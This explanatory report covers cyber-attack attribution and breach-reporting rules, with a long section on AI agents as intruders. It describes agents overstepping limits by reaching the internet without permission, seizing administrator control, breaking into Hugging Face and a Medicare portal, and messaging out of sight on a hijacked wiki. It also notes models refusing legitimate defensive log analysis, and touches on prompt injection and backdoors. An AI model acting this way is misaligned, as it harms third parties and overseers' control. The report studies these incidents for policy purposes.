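The first judgement about the Dyn outage followed a similar pattern, though it was much looser. On 21 October 2016, traffic from hijacked cameras and other household devices overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites became unreachable for some users. The United States had publicly accused Russia of interfering in its presidential election two weeks earlier, and many commentators suspected that a foreign state was behind the attack.

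No government formally blamed a state for the attack, however. Four days after the outage, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that early evidence pointed to a non-state actor. Confirmation came in December 2020, when a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part. The attackers had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline and disrupted Dyn in the process. If the commentary of October 2016 counts as an error, Clapper's statement cast doubt on it within days, but proof took more than four years.

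A company that made either mistake under an attribution-based rule would still have informed the authorities, so the rule would have worked. The result would have been a false alarm, as when officials briefly blamed a Russian hacker for a broken water pump in Illinois in 2011. False alarms waste investigators' time and could do serious harm if a government retaliated against the wrong country.

The record of known attribution errors probably contains too few cases in which a victim mistook a state for an individual. These mistakes are less likely to be discovered than the reverse, because police can search a teenager's home and obtain a guilty plea but can rarely do either with an intelligence officer in Moscow. Counting known cases can't correct for this, because the state's involvement is both why the missing cases matter and why they stay hidden.

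### An experiment with known culprits

Researchers can work around the lack of confirmed culprits by studying a contest in which the organisers record who attacked whom. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) uses data from the 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Each of 20 teams defended its own server while trying to break into the others'. The data contain about 10 million attacks, each labelled with the team that launched it.

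The researchers tested whether software could identify the attacker from the attack code alone, using counts of particular bytes and processor instructions. They trained four kinds of classifier on the earliest 90 per cent of the attacks on each team and tested them on the remaining 10 per cent. The best, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the correct team 37 per cent of the time on average. The other three scored between 26 and 31 per cent. Random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would have scored about 5 per cent.

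Most of the errors came from what the researchers call deception, meaning that several teams used the same code against the same target. Teams captured each other's attacks, repackaged them and sent them on. This shared code made up just under 35 per cent of the distinct attacks, but its reuse by teams that had not launched it first made up almost 90 per cent of all attacks. Whether or not they intended to frame anyone, the borrowing teams caused the same confusion as the hackers who picked up EternalBlue after its release in 2017.

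The researchers then removed some of the copies from the training data. Keeping only the copies from the three teams that had used each piece of code most often raised the score to 42 per cent. Keeping only the copies from the team that had used it first lowered the score to 34 per cent, so knowing who invented an attack was little help in identifying who used it later.

*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016), a second study of the same contest, added a step before the classifier. It used rules to build arguments for or against each suspect. One rule favoured the team that had used a piece of shared code most often, and another ruled out teams whose usual delay before reusing stolen code did not fit. Arguments defeated by stronger ones were discarded, and the classifier chose among the remaining suspects.

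Narrowing the list of suspects from 19 teams to about six raised accuracy to 50 per cent. But the shortened list included the real culprit in only about two-thirds of the tests, and the classifier could not choose a team that was off the list. The model did worst on attacks whose code had not appeared in the training data. These made up almost a fifth of the tests, and it misattributed more than 80 per cent of them. Revised rules put about two and a half more teams per attack back on the list. The real culprit was then on the list 78 per cent of the time, and accuracy rose to 62 per cent, the best result in either study.

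A company investigating an intrusion can make the same mistake by ruling out suspects too early. If its staff rule out states on the first day because they think a state would have been stealthier, no later evidence about individuals will lead them to the right state.

These error rates, between 38 and 74 per cent, do not apply to intrusions at a real company. The classifiers saw only byte and instruction counts, whereas investigators also have logs, server records and sometimes an informant. In other ways the task was easier than a real investigation, because the culprit was always one of 19 known teams, each of which left thousands of examples of its work. A real intruder may be unknown to investigators. No states sponsored the teams, so the results also don't measure how often people mistake a state's hackers for private ones.

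### Language models and published reports

Newer studies test whether large language models, the kind of AI used in ChatGPT and Claude, can name the group behind an attack from a written description. Security teams may rely on such models when investigating intrusions. The tests use real attacks, but they treat security firms' published judgements as the correct answers, and those judgements may themselves be wrong.

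For *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) collected 50 reports in which security firms attributed attacks to a named hacking group. They replaced the names of the groups and their campaigns with placeholders and asked five models to identify the group. They counted an answer as correct if it gave the group's name or one of its aliases, and as plausible if the report lacked the detail to identify the group and the model named a related one.

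GPT-4, the best model overall, was correct in 52 per cent of cases, or 86 per cent if plausible answers are counted as correct. It mistook MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, for APT35, another Iranian group, and the researchers accepted this answer as plausible. It also mistook APT41, a Chinese group, for APT29, a Russian one, partly because both had a history of espionage, and the researchers did not accept that answer. An attribution-based rule would still have worked in both cases, because the model blamed a foreign state.

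GPT-4 may have recalled some of the correct answers from its training data. It was correct on 58 per cent of the reports published before its training data ended and on 42 per cent of the later ones. The groups contained only about 30 and 20 reports, so the gap could be due to chance.

Researchers ran several more tests in 2025. *CyLens (2025)* compared general models with versions its developers had specialised for this work, and the specialised versions did about twice as well. It also criticised a general model for blaming one attack on an "outside attacker" when the expected answer was Mirai. But Mirai is malware whose code has been public since 2016, and the people who attacked Dyn used it too, so the vaguer answer was arguably better.

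*AURA (2025)* asked models to choose among more than 150 known groups, and separately to name the country. The best model at naming the country was right 83 per cent of the time, and its first two guesses always included the right country. The best score for naming the group was 63 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 cases, where one more mistake would lower each score by about three points.

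The 83 per cent figure is encouraging because the country matters more than the group for a reporting rule. But it measures how well the models identified a group's country, which is a narrower task than a company's task of deciding whether any government was involved.

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-5 could identify the groups described in 100 reports. GPT-5 first rewrote each report as a list of facts, with the group's name replaced by "they", and human reviewers removed remaining giveaways, such as a mention of "the Russian GRU hacking group". GPT-5 then identified 39 per cent of the groups. Its score rose to 63 per cent when it could search the web, even though the researchers had reworded the reports to make the answers harder to look up. Much of the task therefore seems to be finding what others have already published. One sample question listed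 three named malware families, a large hint to anyone who can look up which group has used them.

The newest results come from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), which audited eight cybersecurity tests using ten models. The table shows how often the models named the right group, without credit for plausible answers.

| Source | Test | Model | Right group |
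|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues, 2024 | CTIBench, 50 reports | GPT-4 | 52% |
| *CyLens*, February 2025 | Its own test | GPT-4o | 40% |
| *CyLens*, February 2025 | Its own test | Specialised models | 80–84% |
| *AURA*, June 2025 | Over 150 possible groups | GPT-4o | 63% |
| Alam and colleagues, November 2025 | AthenaBench, 100 reports | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Alam and colleagues, November 2025 | AthenaBench, with web search | GPT-5 | 63% |
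| Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 | CTIBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% |
| Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 | AthenaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% |
| Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 | CTIBench | GPT-5.4 | 74% |
| Berriche and colleagues, September 2026 | AthenaBench | GPT-5.4 | 33% |

Models have improved a lot on CTIBench since 2024, but the same model scores about 40 points lower on AthenaBench, which is meant to measure the same skill. The two tests also rank the ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

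Published figures differ partly because of the scoring rule. When one model answered Transparent Tribe and the expected answer was SideCopy, a related group, the answer was wrong under CTIBench's strict rule but earned credit under its lenient one. Switching rules raised one model's score by 30 points for the same answers. Even when Berriche and colleagues applied the same strict rule and procedure to both tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82 per cent on one and 42 per cent on the other. The remaining gap must come mostly from differences in the reports, such as how many clues they contain and how familiar the cases are.

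### From a finished report to a fresh intrusion

A company that has just discovered an intrusion has raw logs instead of a finished report, and its staff must first work out which entries belong to the intruder. In the tests described above, security firms had already done that. *Cyber Defense Benchmark (2026)* tested models on this earlier stage, in which they had to search for signs of an attack without being told where to look. The best model met the passing standard on 5 of 13 categories of attacker behaviour, and the other four models met it on none.

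An investigator could therefore do well on CTIBench and badly early in a real intrusion. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations (2026)*, a survey of the field, similarly reports that good scores on structured questions did not predict good performance on CyberThreat-Eval, a test that follows the steps of analysts' real work.

The published answers may also be wrong. If a false flag deceived a security firm, a model that recognized the deception would be marked wrong. *APTInvestBench (2026)*, which reconstructs attacks from published reports for models to investigate, acknowledges that its labels follow those reports, that some labels name only a piece of malware, and that one keeps a source's tentative attribution. A perfect score on such a test would show that a model agrees with the security industry, whose error rate is unknown.

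False flags need a separate test, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence (2025)* describes one in which a model must decide whether a clue, such as text that imitates another group's tools, was planted to mislead. Even this test would cover only the clues researchers thought to plant, and real attackers can use others.

For a reporting rule, the most serious weakness of these tests is their choice of cases. CTIBench took only reports that named an advanced hacking group, a label that security firms mostly give to state-linked groups, and AthenaBench drew on similar reports. A model that always blamed a state would rarely be wrong about whether a state was involved. The tests contain few or no lone hobbyists and no unsolved intrusions, so they cannot show how often an investigator mistakes a state for a private hacker. They also do not measure the accuracy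 of human investigators, who would make the decision in most companies, with or without a model's help.

The error rates in these studies run from 6 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CTIBench with plausible answers counted as correct, to 100 per cent, for the open model Llama 3.3 on AthenaBench. This wide range reflects the tests more than attribution itself. None of the figures estimates how often a company wrongly concludes that no state was involved, which is the only error that stops a report under an attribution-based rule. The TV5Monde case shows that the rate of that error is above zero, but any more precise figure would be an assumption.

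## What if the intruder is an AI agent?

An AI agent may break into a system without anyone telling it to, so the intrusion may have no culprit in the usual sense, even though people built and started the agent. The victim can still decide whether to report based on the damage, as after any other breach. The developer of the agent's model can report only once it recognises the model as its own, so its duty to report depends on attribution even where the law doesn't mention the intruder's identity.

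### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in part of its production systems. Its staff shut the intruder out, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reconstructed most of what the agents did from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know who was behind the agents or which model they ran on. It considered that the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In both cases, it wrongly assumed that an attacker had chosen the target.

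*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff investigating the attack first gave the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

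OpenAI, whose models were responsible, learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what followed. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its intruder took them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably linked, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

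By its own account, OpenAI first knew on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company, but it had seen them misbehave earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert to a similar test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline, and testing resumed on 7 July, two days before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, but its report does not indicate that any of them revealed the break-in to staff.

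The server name seems decisive only in retrospect, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and was working from its network would have left the same trace. Hugging Face could not have ruled this out from its own logs alone, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials matched. The two companies reached an answer about a week after the intrusion was detected, faster than in most well-known intrusions by states. They could do so because the source came forward and both sides compared evidence, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

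Hugging Face knew about the breach, but it does not train models on the scale that the AI-specific laws cover. Its duties to report came from ordinary breach law. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that European and British data protection rules apply in the same way when the attacker is not human. The AI-specific laws do cover OpenAI, but it did not know until 20 July that it had anything to report. On 16 July, no other developer had reason to think that the unidentified model was its own.

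Counted from when OpenAI did know, the five-day reporting period in the EU's code of practice would have ended on 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) mentions the company's report to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear when OpenAI sent it. By mid-October the Office had followed up with formal requests for information to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

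American officials also had to ask OpenAI for more details. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it "far from clear" that the breach was reportable under any state reporting law. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, but two weeks later Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI had learned of the breach.

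### Governments that heard months later

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the match, but the Australian government waited much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The company apparently had not noticed the breach for the earlier part of that time, and it then spent about a month on its own investigation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

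Uncertainty about the intruder's identity cannot explain that last month of delay, because OpenAI was investigating its own agent. Knowing the culprit may even have encouraged delay, since a company that suspects itself wants to be sure of the facts before admitting responsibility, whereas one that suspects an outsider wants help.

Nobody has established who was responsible in the Canadian case. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, found traces of agents making "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI," it wrote, but the tactics matched other activity from around the same time, which it had attributed to the company. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September.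 The government said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, and OpenAI gave officials an initial briefing while it reviewed the findings.

Transluce had no legal duty to report, and by its own account it was less confident about the intruder's identity than an attribution-based rule would require. Its report still put officials in touch with OpenAI, which alone could search its logs. If the search finds nothing, Canada will at least know that it has an unidentified intruder, who may be a person running their own AI agents.

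Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, knew about several developers' incidents at once. During its tests in May, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Irregular informed the developers in late July, and that they then disclosed the breaches one at a time over seven weeks, with Google last. The public therefore read about a series of separate breakouts. Irregular has since confirmed that all four had the same cause, a fault in the test environment. Constantin argues that this shared cause makes the incidents a story about managing suppliers rather than about what models can do.

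Each developer could have reported its own part accurately and on time, and officials might still have misread the pattern. Irregular was the obvious party to correct them, but the AI-specific reporting laws apply only to developers, not to the firms that test for them. Martin (2026) asked Irregular in August whether the fault had affected other clients, and the company would not answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The organisations whose systems the models entered were even less able to correct officials, because anyone who noticed a break-in in May would have been looking for a hacker, with little chance of guessing that a test had gone wrong.

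### What counts as a "control incident"

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued voluntary practices meant for events like these. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

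The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in July, when a control incident at OpenAI caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 was not a control incident, because the people running it had directed the model.

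The words "any adversarial source" mean that a company can call something a control incident only after concluding that no adversary was behind it. A footnote gives two examples of actions that count as instructed even though the operator never wanted them. One is an action caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The other is an action caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model.

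Suppose a developer's coding agent copies the weights of the company's main public model to an outside server one night. By morning, the security team knows which agent did it, which files it took and where it sent them. How the incident is classified still depends on what else the team finds.

| What the investigation finds | Control incident? | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the files unprompted, as a way to finish its task | Yes | Report within 5 days |
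| A web page the agent had read contained an attacker's hidden instructions | No | Report within 5 days |
| Someone had built a backdoor into the agent's model | No | Report within 5 days |
| An intruder gave the order through a stolen employee account | No | Report within 5 days |
| Nothing conclusive | Undecided | Report within 5 days |

Unlike people who investigate human intruders, the team may have a record of everything the agent read and wrote, which it can search for planted instructions. But the attacker may have since changed a web page the agent read, and a backdoor may respond to a phrase that looks innocent. Often the team can say only that it found no planted instructions. In 2023, OpenAI's executives relied on the same kind of evidence, that the hacker had "no known ties" to a foreign state.

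A company that settles on the first explanation too soon will fix its agent and stop looking for an attacker. That would be the most serious mistake in the table, because in the explanations that fall outside the definition, somebody has deliberately obtained the weights. The ordinary federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers those cases, so the company would still have guidance, but it might have spent its first days following the wrong plan.

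Some events don't fit clearly into either category. In one of Irregular's tests, the operator told OpenAI's model to attack a target, but the model attacked a real website with the same name instead. OpenAI also lists messages between agents among the causes of the July intrusion. Agents that belong to one operator can probably be treated as a group, because the definition refers to "one or more" agents. If the misleading message came from another company's agent, which nobody had directed either, it is unclear whether that agent would be an "adversarial source".

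The agencies set out three separate reporting practices: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". The guidance is voluntary, so a company that puts an event in the wrong category breaks no rule. The agencies also recommend agreeing on severity criteria before an incident happens and opening a channel through which outsiders can report suspected incidents. Someone in Hugging Face's position could use such a channel to send the name of a developer's server.

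Attacks on AI systems and misbehaviour by those systems may not be treated separately for long. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting where more than 400 people considered both together. Its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### The European definition and its gap

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they lead to, so it makes no distinction between a hijacked agent and one that acted unprompted. This definition also excludes failed attempts. The Canadian attempts did no known harm and would probably not qualify in Europe. In the United States, they could count as a control incident, or at least as what the agencies call a near-miss, if the agents were acting on their own.

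Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents of the kind may not be. One source of doubt is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, points out that the test was internal and the model unreleased. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers still dispute how far the Act reaches.

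If the exemption holds, attribution matters again, because the duty to report could depend on which of a developer's models was responsible. In July, an internal prototype did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part. Sol's involvement makes the European case for reporting easier than if the prototype had acted alone. A developer in a similar position would need to know which model did what before it could be sure of its obligations, and Hugging Face's investigators could not have provided that information.

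OpenAI's record with the AI Office suggests that the reporting threshold is uncertain in practice too. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in some 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. The Commission says that the company has filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

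### When the developer may be investigating itself

On Sunday 19 July, an alert from OpenAI's own systems, which its agents were also attacking, led the company to the cause. Something with growing privileges was moving through its research infrastructure, and a spy could have looked much the same. Staff at a company that runs large numbers of agents, some of which break rules, will learn to suspect the agents first, and they will usually be right. An intruder who worked through an agent's account could benefit from that habit. The explanation "it was one of ours" would then end the search before anyone looked for a sponsor, as "he was acting alone" may have done in 2023. No such case has come to light, but a successful one would go undetected.

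The developer's interests could bias its judgment, in either direction, about whether its agent was hijacked or acted on its own. If the agent damaged another company, the developer would be better off if an attacker had hijacked it, because the damage would then be someone else's crime rather than the developer's safety failure. The federal definition of a control incident strengthens this incentive by excluding hijackings. If the loss is the developer's own research, and the developer doesn't want federal law enforcement going through its systems, it is more convenient to conclude that the agent acted on its own. Either bias can arise without bad faith, because investigators who stop once they have a plausible explanation will stop sooner if they like it.

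It can also be hard to say when a company became aware of an incident. OpenAI reports that staff had seen agents using a shared internal system as a message board, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what it meant. A deadline that runs from the company's awareness would start on quite different dates depending on whose awareness counts. Any large organisation has this problem, but it is worse at an AI developer, because researchers who watch agents all day may see odd behaviour as a finding about the model and not think to tell the security team.

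Outside investigators can help, but the developer holds most of the evidence, so they depend on what it gives them. OpenAI's lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike, and OpenAI had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged developers to keep systematic logs of agents' misconduct and to submit the worst cases to independent investigation.

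A report from the victim provides a second record of the incident. After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* compared OpenAI's account with the one Hugging Face had published five days earlier and found that they described materially different routes into Hugging Face. Journalists could spot the discrepancy because Hugging Face had published its account before it knew who the intruder was. The Australian government, which seems to have first heard of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, had no earlier account of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

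## What followed when breaches elsewhere were reported late or misjudged?

In the best-documented cases, late reports did far more damage than wrong guesses about the intruder. In 2011 a Dutch company kept quiet about a break-in for six weeks, and somebody intercepted the internet traffic of hundreds of thousands of people in Iran using what the intruder had taken. A false report of a Russian attack in Illinois that year took up about two weeks of investigators' time. Most victims had a fair idea what kind of intruder they faced but stayed silent. Courts and regulators punished them for concealing or misdescribing the breach, and rarely asked whether they had blamed the right culprit.

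The cases lean towards disaster, because a company that reports late and harms nobody seldom ends up in court papers.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar issued digital certificates, the files that let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. Browsers accepted any certificate the company signed, so whoever controlled its servers could make one in Google's name and pose as Google. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for many of its online services.

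*Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the intruder's first entry to 17 June 2011 and the first forged certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar had a daily check that compared new certificates with its own records, but it had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they saw the forgeries. The next day they found a message from the intruder. On 28 July they learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had tested one of the forged certificates, which gave DigiNotar a lead to Iran within ten days of finding the forgeries.

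DigiNotar told no authority. The Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from two ministers to parliament, confirms that officials first heard of possible trouble from their German counterparts at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran had posted a browser warning on a Google forum. The ministers date DigiNotar's discovery of the breach to 19 June, a month earlier than Fox-IT's final report does, which would mean the company stayed silent for ten weeks.

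DigiNotar's contract already required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the government's digital services agency, according to Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a government audit. The company decided that it had contained the breach and that the intruder had not touched the government's certificates. Both judgements were unreliable. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates, including the one that issued the government's. The duty to report did not depend on the intruder's identity, but DigiNotar failed to meet it because it misjudged how far the intruder had got.

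Large-scale misuse began on 4 August, 16 days after the discovery, and continued until 29 August. Someone redirected Iranian users to false Google pages, where the forged certificate kept most browsers from showing a warning. The browsers checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server, which confirmed it more than 650,000 times. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses in these requests, about 95 per cent of them in Iran, but warned that this was only a rough guide to the number of people.

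A report in July might have protected them, although DigiNotar could not have warned anyone about the forged Google certificate in particular. It had revoked every forged certificate it knew of, but its surviving records did not list that one, and a security firm it consulted on 25 July did not find it either. However, after DigiNotar hired Fox-IT on 30 August, Fox-IT needed only two days to have the server reject every certificate DigiNotar could not account for. If more people had known about the breach in July, someone might have suggested doing the same then.

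DigiNotar's silence about its breach put it out of business. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives "Failure to notify" as the first of three reasons for removing the company from the Firefox browser's list of trusted issuers. Some of the forged certificates were for Mozilla's own website. Earlier that year Comodo, another certificate company, had reported a similar breach immediately, and Mozilla had blocked the forged certificates but kept Comodo on the list. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Meanwhile, officials had to replace certificates across public services, and Dutch lawyers went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper.

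OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, had ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. The bankruptcy trustee objected that OPTA should have investigated further. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), which heard the appeal, ruled that it did not matter whether anyone had misused the certificates, partly because nobody could reconstruct what the hacker had done. The intruder had been able to alter the logs, so a lack of evidence there did not rule out misuse. The court counted that uncertainty against DigiNotar because it had let the intruder in.

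The intruder's identity is still not fully settled. Fox-IT found traces pointing to Iran, including one connection in which the intruder forgot to hide behind another computer. It also found a signature that had turned up at Comodo. Someone calling himself Comodohacker claimed both break-ins and said he was 21 and worked alone. The targets suggest a government's interest, but Fox-IT thought the attackers had probably fed false entries to the servers that translate website names into addresses, which they could have done without help from Iran's internet providers. If the duty to report had depended on who the intruder was, DigiNotar could have argued that it had seen only a lone hacker claiming credit and no evidence of a state.

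### Yahoo

Yahoo had a good idea within days who was behind its 2014 breach, but took 21 months to tell the public about it. The SEC (2018) found that Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels", including usernames, phone numbers, encrypted passwords and security questions. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the team knew by then that the theft affected at least 108 million users. Bressler, another law firm, says Yahoo also knew the hackers had links to the Russian government.

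Yahoo disclosed in its annual report for 2016 that executives and lawyers had known of a state-sponsored intruder in late 2014, and that the company had consulted law enforcement and warned 26 users the intruder had targeted. An attribution-based rule would therefore have required a report, and officials got at least a partial one without it. But Yahoo seems to have treated the breach as spying on a few people. It conceded in the same annual report that its legal team knew enough in 2014 to justify much more inquiry and did not pursue it. Yahoo's belief that a spy was responsible may have made the theft of everyone else's data seem incidental.

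Yahoo disclosed the breach in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, and said a "state-sponsored actor" had taken data from at least 500 million accounts. Within a week, the security firm InfoArmor argued instead that professional criminals had stolen the data and sold some of it to a state-backed buyer. The records InfoArmor had seen may have come from a separate theft in 2013, which Yahoo had not yet discovered, so Yahoo and InfoArmor may have been describing different thefts.

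In March 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, and two criminal hackers over the 2014 Yahoo breach. According to the indictment, the officers wanted access to the accounts of journalists, officials and company employees. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, also searched users' email for gift card numbers and used stolen contacts to send spam. An investigator who saw only that activity would have taken him for an ordinary thief. The other hacker, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada and broke into individual accounts for a fee. He pleaded guilty, and his lawyers maintained that he had not known he was working for Russian intelligence. If so, even a full and honest confession from him might not have revealed that a state was involved.

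The SEC fined Yahoo $35 million for failing to disclose a 2014 data breach. This was its first such penalty against a listed company, according to Gray, Bower and colleagues (2018) in *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach*. Yahoo had kept telling investors that breaches might happen, and had not consulted its auditors or outside lawyers about whether to disclose this one. The SEC did not object to Yahoo's view of who was responsible. Verizon had already cut its purchase price by $350 million to $4.48 billion after Yahoo disclosed this theft and another (the final price is from PBS's *Company formerly known as Yahoo will pay $35 million*). Yahoo, by then called Altaba, neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

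### Uber

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, saying they had copied the company's data and demanding money. They had taken records on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before the email.

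Uber paid the pair, whose names it did not yet know, $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally paid far less. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. When Uber's staff identified them in January 2017, Sullivan's team had them sign again under their real names. The company told neither the FTC nor the police. A new chief executive asked about the incident later that year. Prosecutors alleged that Sullivan then altered a summary to leave out the stolen data and wrongly claim that Uber had identified the hackers before paying them. Uber disclosed the breach in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan.

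Uber correctly judged that the intruders were private individuals who wanted money, and both pleaded guilty in 2019. Under a rule that covered only foreign states, the company would not have had to report the breach. But prosecutors found that both men attacked other technology companies after Uber kept quiet. When a company stays silent about a lone hacker, the harm may fall on the hacker's next victim, and the company has little reason to take that harm into account.

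Uber paid American states $148 million to settle claims over its year-long delay in disclosing a data breach, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €600,000 for missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it from the authorities. He was sentenced to three years' probation.

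On appeal, Sullivan argued that the hackers had committed no felony because their agreements with Uber had authorised their access. In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company cannot authorise a break-in after it has happened, and rejected his objections to the jury instructions. The court amended the opinion in November 2025 and declined to rehear the case. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* quotes Judge Margaret McKeown on the need for openness "especially when such failures are the subject of federal investigation". Sullivan took the case to the Supreme Court in March 2026.

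The ruling makes it harder for a company to use a contract to settle who an intruder was. It does not make every unreported breach a crime, because misprision requires some act of concealment as well as silence, and the obstruction charge depended on the FTC's open investigation. Nothing in the published accounts of OpenAI's 2023 breach suggests either offense.

### SolarWinds and four of its customers

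SolarWinds disclosed its breach quickly and was frank about what it did not know. On 12 December 2020 the security firm FireEye warned SolarWinds that someone had hidden malicious code in its network management software, Orion, as a way into customers' systems. Two days later SolarWinds told investors it had been advised that a foreign state was probably responsible, but had not verified this itself.

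The SEC nevertheless sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had exaggerated the company's security for years and that the December filing had left out earlier warnings from two customers. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about that filing, which SolarWinds had written within days of discovering the breach and with incomplete information. Only the claims about a security statement on the company's website went forward.

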